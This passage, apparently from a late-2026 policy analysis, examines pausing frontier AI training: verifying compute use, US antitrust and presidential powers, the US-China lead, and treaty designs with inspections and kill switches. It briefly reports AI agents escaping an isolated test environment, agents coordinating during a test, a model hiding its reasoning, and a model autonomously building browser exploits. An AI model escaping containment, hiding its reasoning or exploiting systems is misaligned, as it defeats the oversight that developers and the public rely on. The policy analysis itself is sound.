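Inspectors would need less new technology to count chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates joint monitoring of everything that enters or leaves a data centre as highly feasible within two years, and cites the START nuclear arms treaty as a precedent. Cameras inside would show whether anyone removed, added or modified chips. These measures would expose little about a company's models, but they couldn't show what the chips were computing.

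A proposed treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would combine both kinds of check. Inspectors would continuously monitor chip use on site, and owners would have to switch off any chips whose use the inspectors couldn't adequately verify. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, increasingly uses round-the-clock surveillance, according to the proposal.

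Chip tracking would record who owns each chip and where it is, extending the count beyond the data centre. A proposed American law, the Chip Security bill, would require location checks for exported advanced chips. Mowshowitz lists it among three bills that Amodei wants Congress to pass.

### Why training is easier to check than research

Outsiders could notice a frontier pretraining run by its length, the huge number of chips it needs, the many employees involved, or the new model it produces. Baker and colleagues point out that a developer who broke a halt would have a more capable model with a suspicious training history.

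AI-assisted research is much less visible. An engineer who asks a new model to fix a bug may be working on the company's website or on the code that will train the next model, and the chips do much the same work in both cases. If the barred research used 500 of a company's 100,000 chips, it would take up half a percent of the company's compute, a twelfth of the error that Larsen and Dean expect. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for activities that use thousands of chips for months, and they doubt that power sensors or staff reports would reliably detect small-scale use of a model.

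Someone also has to decide which research a rule such as Amodei's waiting period bars. In a passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei describes a spectrum of ways to use AI in building AI, from routine tasks that AI has done for years, such as writing code to filter data, to models that build their successors with no human involvement.

The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could classify a model's activity with some practice. It would like exceptions for testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop them if they made the rule too complicated or easy to abuse. A ban on all internal use would be simpler to check, because the auditor would mainly need to know who had access to the model. But it would stop safety researchers from studying the newest model.

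### Telling safety work from capability work

A compute cap raises a similar classification problem. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce the kind those people prefer. Safety researchers helped develop the method to make AI systems do what people want, and it also made chatbots much more useful. An auditor could reasonably have called it either safety or capability research.

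How research is classified can matter more than how many chips it uses. Suppose a company reports that it spends 15 percent of its compute on capability research, which is the maximum under Larsen and Dean's cap, and another 12 percent on safety research. If the auditor decides that half of the safety work improves capabilities, the company's capability share rises to 21 percent, even though both sides agree on how many chip-hours were used.

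The AI Futures Project prefers compulsory publication, which would spare auditors most of this judgment. Under the group's alternative, auditors would confirm that the work was for safety and estimate how much the company could gain by using the findings in frontier models. The government would then adjust the share of compute that the company must devote to safety. This allows for research that improves both safety and capabilities, but auditors would have to understand the work almost as well as the company's own scientists. EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, also stressed that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

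Stricter rules largely avoid this problem. If a company must use all its compute to serve customers, auditors don't have to classify any research, though they do have to confirm that the customers are genuine and that the company isn't training on their data. A switched-off data centre is even easier to check. Rules that give companies more freedom therefore require more trust in auditors' judgment.

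### Why states are harder to check than companies

The US government could require an American company to admit auditors, punish it for false records and protect employees who report violations. No outside authority has the same power over the US or Chinese government. A state could also intimidate whistleblowers or restrict what inspectors see.

The AI Futures Project thinks an agreement between states would need stronger checks based on hardware, such as network taps. The states would also have to agree on the auditors. Without preparation, each country might have to shut down most of its AI chips temporarily, because inspectors would have no better way to confirm that it had stopped training.

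Baker and colleagues think staff interviews, whistleblower programmes and intelligence gathering could provide some assurance with relatively little preparation, whereas their technical methods will probably remain possible to defeat until researchers make substantial progress. Intelligence agencies can work without the other country's consent, but they may be unable to share their evidence.

Undeclared data centres would be the hardest thing to rule out, because auditors can't install meters in a building they don't know about. The AI Futures Project calls computing power outside an agreement's monitoring "dark compute", but doesn't estimate how much there might be. Inspectors could compare manufacturers' sales with the chips they find. If manufacturers had sold a country a million chips and inspectors counted 960,000, the other 40,000 might be broken, resold or running in secret. Satellite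 images and intelligence could help narrow down the possibilities.

Electricity use is a less specific clue, because factories and ordinary data centres need a lot of power too. Nuclear inspectors have a useful rule that lets them presume a country is breaking the agreement if it refuses to cooperate over a suspicious site. To find such sites, inspectors checking a pause would need reliable records of chip sales, which are much easier to keep from the start than to reconstruct after the chips have changed hands.

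## Who in the United States could order a pause or lawfully agree to one?

Rival companies might break American law if they agreed among themselves to pause, even if auditors could verify the pause perfectly. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade", and it does not exempt agreements made with good intentions. Congress could remove the problem by ordering a pause itself. The President could slow AI development in several ways without a new law, but Congress did not write any of those powers with a halt to training in mind.

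### How courts judge agreements between competitors

American courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. They treat a few kinds as illegal *per se*, whatever the justification. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output. If three bakeries shared a delivery van, a court would consider whether the arrangement made bread cheaper or dearer. If they agreed to bake fewer loaves, the court would find the agreement illegal whatever their reasons. A pause is, in form, an agreement to stop developing and releasing products, so a court could well treat it as a restriction on output and therefore illegal *per se*.

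Courts sometimes weigh the effects of an agreement between competitors, rather than treating it as automatically illegal, when the arrangement is unfamiliar or the industry can't exist without cooperation. In 1984, the Supreme Court took this approach to limits on televised college football, because teams can't play one another without agreeing on rules, but it still struck the limits down. AI companies could argue that no court has seen a safety pause before, but they couldn't argue that they need one to build models.

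Even under the rule of reason, safety may not count as a defence. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected a engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because price competition would endanger the public. The Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault" on the policy of the Sherman Act, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. A company therefore has to put its safety argument in terms of competition. For example, it could say that a common test helps customers compare models. The main argument for a pause is that competition itself has become too dangerous, which is very close to the argument the Court rejected.

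In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) thinks a court might be more lenient towards an agreement to pause AI, since the harm could be catastrophic and would fall largely on people who had no part in any sale. But judges also have reason to distrust companies that agree to slow down, because slower progress can suit every company in an industry and still be bad for everyone else. In 1969, the Justice Department sued the largest American carmakers for conspiring to hold back pollution controls, and the companies settled.

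### A shared test, a shared warning and a shared halt

It would probably be lawful for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to design a shared test of whether a model can hack into a power station, and for each to publish its own scores. Felstead expects most joint testing to survive the rule of reason, and the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 requires courts to apply that standard to many joint research projects. Companies that notify the government of such a project also limit the damages they would owe if they lost a lawsuit. OpenAI and Anthropic already tested each other's public models in 2025.

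The legal risk grows if the companies attach consequences to the test, such as agreeing not to sell any model that fails or persuading cloud providers to turn away developers who refuse to take it. In 1961, the Supreme Court let a maker of gas burners sue after an industry association denied the burners its seal of approval and utilities declined to supply gas for them. The association had presented its seal as a judgment of safety and quality.

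Exchanging information about risks is also fairly safe if the companies are careful about what they include. OpenAI could tell Anthropic that its agents had coordinated with one another during a test, and explain how it noticed. But if it added that its next model would therefore be three months late, Anthropic would learn that it could take its time or keep its prices up. Felstead warns that sharing release dates and pricing plans can weaken competition even without a formal agreement. An intermediary could remove such details before passing on a warning.

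Some warnings between AI companies may have stronger protection from antitrust law. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts companies from that law when they exchange information to prevent or investigate cyberattacks. The exemption could cover a report of how agents broke into a server, but probably not a finding that a model hides its reasoning. Congress wrote the Act to expire in 2025 and then relied on short extensions, so it is a poor basis for a permanent arrangement. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for information and assistance about "frontier model risk". The draft would help companies warn each other, but it doesn't clearly let them agree to pause.

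An agreed six-month halt to training is by far the most legally risky of the three. If the companies signed a contract to halt, a court could condemn it without considering the risks that prompted it. The 1993 research law wouldn't help, because it excludes agreements that restrict the marketing or distribution of products. The parts that would make the halt credible, such as audits, notices and penalties for cheating, would also be the best evidence of a conspiracy. Felstead suggests amending the law to allow pauses that respond to specific dangers, have a time limit and follow a transparent process that others can review.

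A successful private plaintiff normally receives three times the loss. Suppose 50 million subscribers convince a court that the halt made their subscriptions worth $2 less a month. Over six months they lose $600 million, so the companies owe $1.8 billion. State attorneys general can also sue, whatever the federal government thinks of the pause.

The legal risk of agreeing to a pause depends heavily on the agreement's design. Alaga and Schuett's version with a shared auditor, in which each company signs its own contract, is easier to defend than a direct agreement, but one company's failed test would still restrict another's output. A company that stops alone faces little legal risk because it has made no agreement. OpenAI, for example, said in late September that it was pausing training for a second time, after its agents had again escaped an isolated test environment.

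Several companies could also stop one after another, each watching what the others did, since courts don't treat parallel behaviour alone as a conspiracy. This is legally safer but fragile, because no company has promised to wait for the others. Felstead quotes an essay in which Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. If a rival accepted that in writing, the arrangement would be much more like an agreement.

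### The lawsuit of September 18

On September 18, 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They say the companies made the agreement largely on September 12, when Amodei published his first essay on pacing. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported his proposals the same day.

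The plaintiffs' economic argument is simply that customers get less for their money if rivals agree to improve their products more slowly. It is harder to show that the companies agreed. Amodei's essay proposed that they agree on limits later, which is weak evidence that they had already done so. The plaintiffs would also have to show that the agreement caused a slowdown, but OpenAI had paused some of its training for its own security reasons before the essay appeared.

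Part of what the companies said may be protected in any case. Since 1961, the Supreme Court has generally allowed competitors to campaign together for a law, even one that would reduce competition. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs don't object to companies asking the government for AI regulation or an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer argues that private deals between powerful companies are a dangerous way to keep AI under control, and many supporters of a pause would agree.

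No ruling or dismissal had been reported by early December. Even if the suit fails, it gives company lawyers a good reason to forbid conversations about pacing, because a company can spend years and a lot of money defeating such a claim.

### Do the companies need a waiver?

In the September 12 essay, Amodei asked the government to host safety talks between companies or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting work.

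Altman is probably right about testing, warnings and anything OpenAI does alone. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, likewise thinks existing law allows more joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests. But the shared capability limits that Altman and Brockman proposed in November are riskier, because they would look much like an agreement to restrict output.

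The law also makes Amodei's request hard to grant, because a reliable waiver has to come from a statute. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can promise not to sue, but they can't stop customers or states from suing. Informal encouragement from the White House wouldn't protect companies either. In 1940, the Supreme Court rejected that defense from oil companies, which had argued that federal officials knew of and approved their scheme to prop up prices.

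Most antitrust specialists on a panel assembled by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) would rather not have an antitrust exemption for AI safety agreements. The Chamber asked whether antitrust law should treat an agreement to slow or coordinate new AI capabilities, which the companies believe safety requires, as "ordinary procompetitive safety cooperation" or as something needing special protection. The most common answer was that companies need no exemption but would benefit from guidance. One panellist pointed to industries that had used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. Another thought AI developers had shown that they lacked the right incentives, and preferred regulation in advance. A third worried that if agencies accepted safety as an excuse, they would soon have to accept other social goals too.

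The guidance the panel prefers suits joint testing and shared warnings much better than a halt. The two agencies could say that they would judge joint testing by its effects, and companies could ask the Justice Department for a letter about a specific plan. But a company considering a six-month halt needs protection from private lawsuits, and neither the guidance nor a letter provides it.

The agencies have also had no guidelines on collaborations since December 2024, when they withdrew the ones from 2000. Under those guidelines, they presumed that some collaborations were lawful, for example if the partners held no more than 20 percent of a market. By July 2026 the agencies were working on new guidelines, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, had asked them to address AI safety specifically.

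Getting an antitrust exemption through Congress looks difficult. Gold (2026) reported one attempt in September in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies permission to work together. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request a ruse. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubts that companies are sincere when they ask for safety rules and antitrust exemptions at once, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. A later Law360 headline reads *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

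The two requests are compatible, since a company that wants everyone to slow down could reasonably try both routes. But the suspicion has a basis, because if the four leading companies may agree on how fast AI improves, they could choose a speed that keeps a fifth from catching up. An exemption would therefore need an outsider to approve each agreement, which would be close to regulation.

### What the President could order now

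In August, the AI Futures Project claimed that the government could already require American companies to pace frontier development, with "essentially no further preparation". This is plausible in practice, because a rule such as "use all your chips to serve customers" is simple to state and check, but the President may not have the legal authority to impose it. The group mentions the Defense Production Act only as a way to control the supply of compute, and concedes that some proposals, including an agency that could compel audits, may need Congress.

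| Existing power | What it clearly allows | Could it support a pause? |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act: allocation | Directing materials, services and facilities to national defence | Perhaps, through control of chips, but nobody has tested it |
| Defense Production Act: voluntary agreements | Supervised cooperation between companies, with an antitrust defence | Possibly, if the companies are willing |
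| Export controls | Licences for sending technology abroad or sharing it with foreigners | Only indirectly |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Blocking transactions with foreign interests in response to a foreign threat | Poorly suited to American companies training models at home |
| Procurement | Conditions on what federal agencies buy | Only for companies that want the contracts |

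The Defense Production Act of 1950 is the strongest candidate for a legal basis for ordering a pause. It lets the President allocate materials, services and facilities "to promote the national defense", and presidents have used it to prohibit things as well as to require them. In April 2020, for example, the federal government used it to ban unapproved exports of masks and gloves. But to control a material across the civilian market, the President must find that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that the country can't otherwise meet its defence needs without serious disruption. Chips might qualify, but it would be odd to argue that national defence requires companies to use them for serving customers instead of training models. An order to reserve some chips for cyber defence would be easier to justify, but companies could keep training on the rest.

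In 2023, President Biden used other parts of the Act to order developers to report very large training runs. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Officials could use a similar order to learn who was training what, but not to make anyone stop.

The Act's lesser-known section on voluntary agreements might answer Amodei's request. If the President finds a threat to national defence, officials can bring competitors together to write an agreement, and companies that follow it have a defence against antitrust claims. The Attorney General must first find that no less anticompetitive agreement would achieve the same purpose. The government has used this section to secure merchant ships for the military and medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic. Both uses were meant to increase supply, so a pause would stretch the section's purpose. But the Act's definition of national defence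 includes protecting critical infrastructure, and officials could cite the attack on Hugging Face to argue that unsafe training threatens it. Unlike the allocation power, which lapses unless Congress renews it, this section is permanent.

The remaining powers give the government only limited control over training. Under export controls, showing restricted technology to a foreign colleague inside the United States can count as an export, so officials could slow a laboratory that employs many foreign researchers, but its American staff could carry on. Emergency economic powers require a threat that comes largely from abroad, and in February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that they don't authorise tariffs, so judges may be wary of another novel use. The government can also set conditions on what it buys, as Trump did in July 2025 when he required the language models that agencies buy to be politically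 neutral, but a company that earns most of its money elsewhere could give up the contract.

Courts have limited presidents who stretch old statutes. In 1952, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so. More recently, the Court has required clear permission from Congress for government decisions of great economic importance, which would surely include a general halt to frontier training.

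The AI Futures Project's claim is therefore too strong if it means that the President could make an unwilling company pause for long. An objecting company would have a good chance of getting a judge to suspend the order. If the leading companies wanted to pause and needed only assurance that the others would too, they might not challenge the order, and it could work for a few months even if its legality were doubtful.

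A new law would be a much sounder basis for a pause. Felstead points out that companies obeying a legal duty to stop aren't conspiring, so the antitrust problem would largely disappear. FRONTIER would impose such a duty, but only in an emergency.

States could also act, and the AI Futures Project thinks state enforcement might be enough for some of its proposals. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have their headquarters in California, so its legislature could order a pause or authorise the companies to agree on one. Since 1943, the Supreme Court has exempted anticompetitive conduct from federal antitrust law when a state deliberately adopts it as policy and, for private companies, actively supervises it. However, companies could move their training out of state, and Congress could override the law. In December 2025, Trump also ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge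 state AI laws in court.

### Whether elected officials would act

The main federal obstacle to a pause is President Trump. In September, he rejected calls to regulate AI, described efforts to limit it as part of a "conspiracy", and said that strong regulation would drive the companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy". Later that month, he signed the White House Accord, which is voluntary. Huamani reported that several leading Democrats wanted sweeping regulation, while Republicans mostly followed Trump. Hawley's opposition to an exemption that would let the companies cooperate doesn't fit this division neatly, since a senator who distrusts the companies that much can still want the government to control them.

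The Congress elected in the November 2026 midterms meets on January 3, 2027. Any bill that hasn't passed by then dies, so FRONTIER's sponsors would have to reintroduce it and restart the committee process. A bill that Trump opposed would need two-thirds majorities in both chambers to become law, whichever party controls them. So a mandatory federal pause is unlikely before 2029 without Trump's support, unless a serious incident changes many Republicans' minds.

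The public seems more open to slowing down than the White House. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute in autumn 2025, 64 percent of American adults said either that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or that it should never be developed. Only 5 percent supported fast, unregulated development. The institute campaigns for a ban. People who want proof of safety before superhuman AI is developed may not support a six-month halt to today's training, given its drawbacks and the possibility that China would carry on. The survey also predates the attack on Hugging Face, which may have changed opinions in either direction.

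A long halt is harder even for willing companies because they pay for data centres under multi-year contracts and would still owe the money while training stopped. Suppose a company owes $30 billion a year for compute and uses 64 percent of it to make models more capable, as in Larsen and Dean's example. A six-month halt would leave it paying $9.6 billion for capacity it had planned to use for research. It could sell some of that capacity to customers, but probably at lower prices if every rival were doing the same. Builders and chipmakers would also lose future orders, and they can lobby against a pause even if the AI companies support it.

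Anthropic's stock-market listing in November adds pressure from shareholders, though the law gives its directors considerable freedom. They must balance profit against a stated public purpose because the company is a public benefit corporation, and American courts rarely second-guess honest business decisions. Investors can still sell their shares or vote against directors. They didn't punish the six-week training delay, but a year-long pause while competitors continued would require far more patience from them.

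## Could a pause work without China, and could China be brought in?

Congress could order every American company to stop training frontier models, but Chinese developers could carry on. How long the US could pause before losing its lead depends on how far behind Chinese developers are now and how fast they would advance without new American models to learn from.

### How long is the American lead?

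Published estimates of the gap run from about two months to a year and a half, partly because they measure different things. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) takes the best model with published weights, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first matched its score on a general index. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4, and 93 days on December 3. Measured this way, the gap grows by a day every day until the next open release closes some of it, so an average is more useful than a single reading. Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months on its own index, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gets 4.4 months using time horizons.

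The measured gap also depends on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* compares scores on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on public questions and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably a better guide.

Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates a longer gap in cybersecurity than the general indexes show, based on GLM-5.3 from China's Z.ai. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the cyber gap at four to seven months in July, and its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the gap has stayed broadly the same since. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November, did about as well on three new cyber ranges as Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June.

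Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* gives the longest estimate, saying that open models have always been 6 to 18 months behind. That is hard to reconcile with Raschka's figures, in which DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at its release and Llama 3.1 only 71. But Raschka compares only publicly available models. American companies have stronger unreleased models, so their real lead is longer, unless Chinese companies are holding back equally good ones.

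The AI Futures Project's estimate of four to eight months falls in the middle of this range. The project also estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, which depends on how fast China advances as well as on the size of the gap. A four-month gap means that Chinese models are now where American ones were four months ago. China would close it in four months only by advancing as fast as American companies did. If China needed 12 months to cover four to eight months of American progress, it would be moving at between a third and two thirds of that speed. In its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI expects a US-only pause to gain about six months, which implies that China would hardly slow down.

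### Would Chinese progress slow down too?

The disagreement is largely about distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. This is much easier than discovering how to produce such answers from scratch. Chinese developers can also read published research and, if spies get into American companies, use stolen methods or weights.

In September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported. Reuters reported in November that one US official considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. During talks in July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique.

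A company that progresses mainly by copying can get close to the best American model but would struggle to pass it. If American companies stopped, the copying company would catch up with the models on sale and then slow down sharply, while a company that relies mainly on its own research would keep going and take the lead.

*America First*, an essay written in response to the *Pacing the Frontier* statement, asks whether the US could therefore slow the whole world without a treaty. The essay, which is speculative by its own account, says Moonshot's Kimi K3 definitely borrowed something from American models, but it also credits Chinese laboratories with several techniques that American companies have since adopted. It suggests measuring how much of each foreign model's ability comes from public American models. Without that measurement, the short gap between Chinese and American models is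 weak evidence of heavy copying, because talented researchers with fewer chips could also produce models a few months behind the frontier.

The essay also points out that American companies could release models more slowly without slowing their internal work nearly as much. That would preserve the American lead and leave foreign developers with less to copy. But it would do little about the danger that led many people to ask for a pause, because companies could still use their newest models to speed up AI research.

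### The case for pausing alone, and the case against

The AI Futures Project argues that a US-only pause is worthwhile even if China doesn't join. China might slow down too, since it also has reason to fear losing control of AI. If it didn't, the US could use the pause to gain experience that would help with a later treaty, and could speed up again if China came close to overtaking it.

The group's best argument is that the US could end up with a larger usable lead by pausing than by racing, if companies used the pause to protect their weights and methods from theft. American companies can't yet keep out state-backed hackers, so China might get a superhuman model soon after an American company built one. A six-month research lead would then be worth very little.

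Amodei opposes a general pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. The AI Futures Project's figures imply that a six-month pause would use up half the time the US lead over China allows. If that lead is only four months, and Chinese developers can keep advancing at the American pace on their own, the same pause would leave the US two months behind.

The plan to speed up again also requires American officials to know how close China is. Public estimates already differ by several months, and officials would have to rely on intelligence if a Chinese company approaching the frontier stopped publishing its models. Companies would also need time to restart large training runs.

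Lifland thinks a US pause would show China that the US was serious, but Chinese leaders might see less reason to make concessions to a country that had already paused. The US could reduce this problem by announcing an end date and offering to extend the pause if China joined.

On most of these estimates, a halt of two or three months therefore seems short enough to preserve some of the lead, especially if companies use the time to improve security. A year would use up the whole lead even on the AI Futures Project's relatively high estimate.

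### What export controls can do

Amodei wants the US to keep restricting exports while it negotiates with China. In October 2022, the US began broad restrictions on selling China advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, and it has changed the rules several times since. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI compute has gone to the US and about 10 percent to China.

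That difference matters most if Chinese developers have to advance without American models to copy, because they would need chips for their own experiments and large training runs. Controls therefore make a temporary US-only pause safer. They do much less to stop distillation, since a developer can learn from a model's answers with far less compute than the model's maker used. They also don't stop someone from stealing weights, although the thief would still need chips to run many copies of the model.

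In the longer term, the controls encourage China to make its own chips, which inspectors would later have to track. MIRI's draft treaty already describes China's growing chip industry as a complication. The controls also cause resentment, and *America First* notes that Chinese leaders have publicly opposed "new historical injustices" in AI.

The US could offer to relax its export controls as part of a deal. Under MIRI's draft, members could normally buy AI chips from one another if inspectors tracked every chip. Both the US and China would have to approve sales of chip-making machines, because a country that built its own factories could supply itself for years after leaving the deal. China would gain legal access to American chips and, in return, let foreigners check how it used them.

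### Is China willing?

There is some evidence that Chinese officials take the danger seriously, but much less that they would accept limits on their own developers. During the Chinese state visit to the US in September, the two countries agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could stop one side from mistaking a runaway AI system for a deliberate attack, but it doesn't limit what either country builds. The US and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in June 1963 and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests that August, but they didn't agree to limit their long-range missiles until 1972.

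On November 3, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. China could use such a law to enforce a pause on its companies, but it could also pass one purely for domestic reasons, such as controlling what chatbots say.

That month, Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language about existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. An essay in Qiushi can indicate what the leadership is prepared to discuss, but it doesn't commit the government to anything. China was also absent from the Paris Call, whose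 commitments are much weaker than a pause.

Less encouragingly, China still allows its companies to publish the weights of their best models, and nobody can recall those copies. Bogaart and colleagues report that GLM-5.3, acting alone in a controlled test, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. A government preparing to restrict dangerous AI would probably stop such releases first.

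American officials could make China a small offer to learn more about whether it would cooperate. For example, they could propose that each government notify the other before its companies begin a very large training run, which MIRI suggests as an early step towards its proposed treaty. The officials would learn something even if China refused.

### Two designs for an agreement

MIRI's draft would stop progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades. It develops an idea from *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which borrowed from treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. The other design is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 that recommends a policy called Plan A. In the scenario, the US and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 and let AI improve slowly in the meantime.

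| | MIRI's draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | No training above 10^24 operations; ban on research that advances frontier AI | A temporary stop to all new training, then slower progress under joint rules |
| Members | Led by the US and China, open to all countries | A US-China deal that extends to the rest of the world |
| Enforcement | Inspections, sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes | Tracked chips and published research |
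| Exit | A year's notice, and the departing country gives up its large AI clusters | Destruction of chips added since the deal |

MIRI's draft would limit training runs to 10^24 operations, which is a hundredth of California's threshold for a frontier model and about a quarter of what DeepSeek used to train R1. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, while anyone could do smaller runs freely. The draft would also allow up to 10^23 operations of further training on existing models, because it's too late to retrieve the published ones.

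A compute limit becomes weaker as developers learn to train more efficiently. The draft assumes that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three every year. If that continued, a permitted run would match one of today's 10^26-operation models after just over four years. The draft therefore also bans research into better frontier methods, and would enforce the ban with penalties, interviews and auditors inside high-risk organisations. The ban is drastic, but without it a treaty would have to keep lowering its compute limit, and inspectors would eventually have to check home computers.

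MIRI would lift the restrictions only when it was safe enough to do so. Its suggested criteria include years of demonstrated success in alignment research and a consensus that the field's methods would work on superintelligence.

*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes a cruder start, in which each country declares its chips and all new training stops, while existing models continue to serve customers. After long negotiations, training resumes under a system called total research transparency, in which frontier companies must publish their algorithms. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, data centres used for training would publish their activity, while those serving customers would stay private.

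Publishing the research would let scientists everywhere look for dangerous practices, and would leave companies with fewer secrets to race for. Several companies in different countries would reach similar abilities, so no single project could build an overwhelming lead.

### Could a member cheat or leave?

Hidden chips are a problem for both designs. In its draft, MIRI expects intelligence agencies to find data centres with 10,000 H100s (an Nvidia AI chip introduced in 2022), but is unsure whether they would find those with 1,000. Sixteen H100s would take about two years to reach the training limit, so 1,000 would take about 12 days. In a year, they could train a model with 30 times the permitted compute. That would be a serious violation, but less than a third of California's threshold. Cheating on that scale would probably not produce superintelligence with today's methods, though it could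 with better ones.

Under the draft agreement, a surprise inspection of a suspicious site needs the consent of the whole Executive Council, whose only initial members are the US and China. Each could therefore veto an inspection of its own territory. The agreement would be stronger if an accused country had no vote on whether to inspect it.

If diplomacy failed, a member could act on credible evidence without first getting the council's approval. It could hack a project, seize its chips or, as a last resort, bomb its data centre. Other members would promise not to retaliate against justified actions, and the council would review each one later. This threat might deter a small country, but an American strike on a Chinese data centre could start a war between nuclear powers, even if they had promised not to retaliate. For the US and China, the agreement would depend much less on this threat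 than on each believing that superintelligence would endanger its own country too.

A country that left the pause openly would be nearly as dangerous as one that cheated. Under MIRI's draft, a departing country would have to remove or disable its large AI clusters and chip-making equipment, and could still face military action if it pursued superintelligence. But a government that wanted to race would have strong reasons to refuse. North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and built weapons despite sanctions.

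Plan A is meant to make leaving the deal pointless. One option is for each country to control kill switches in the other's new data centres, so that if the deal collapsed, both would lose the chips they had added since signing. This partly addresses the concern that unused compute would build up during a slowdown and then cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities.

But a kill switch can't destroy knowledge. Suppose the deal lasts ten years and training methods become 50 percent more efficient each year. A country that then left with only its original chips could train as if it had 58 times its original compute. Plan A is meant to slow the discovery of better algorithms, though total transparency would also give secret projects access to any discoveries.

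One commenter on the plan wanted strict limits on sharing such research, with Chinese and American officials present in each other's laboratories. Another replied that both governments would then learn of a breakthrough and could each use it secretly. The limits would therefore work better against terrorists and small companies than against the two governments with the most chips.

*AI 2040: Is It Actually a Deal?* raises another objection, that either country could use the kill switches to cripple the other's economy if it were willing to sacrifice its own. China might do this if it depended less on AI chips, or threaten it during an unrelated dispute. The US currently has about seven times as much AI compute as China, so it could have more to lose. Both countries would keep their older chips, but after several years of growth these would be a small share of the total. Negotiators could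 limit the danger by letting each country disable only the other's training chips, so that hospitals and banks could keep running existing models.

### Countries that don't join

A deal between only the US and China would also lose its effect over time. In its draft, MIRI expects the next closest developer to catch up within a couple of years unless the limits apply everywhere. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) argues that a partnership of "bridge powers", countries other than the US and China, could build frontier models. Such countries might see a US-China halt as their chance to catch up, or as an attempt by the two leaders to keep everyone else behind.

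Countries that stayed out of a US-China agreement would have difficulty getting enough chips. According to Epoch AI, all countries except the US and China have together received about 18 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022. Under MIRI's draft agreement, members would normally refuse to sell non-members any more chips or chip-making machines. This could be effective because TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced machines for printing them.

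The US and China would therefore need Taiwan and the Netherlands to cooperate from the start. Taiwan would have difficulty formally signing an agreement because China claims the island, but it already accepts international nuclear inspections without belonging to the non-proliferation treaty. MIRI suggests a similar arrangement for chips.

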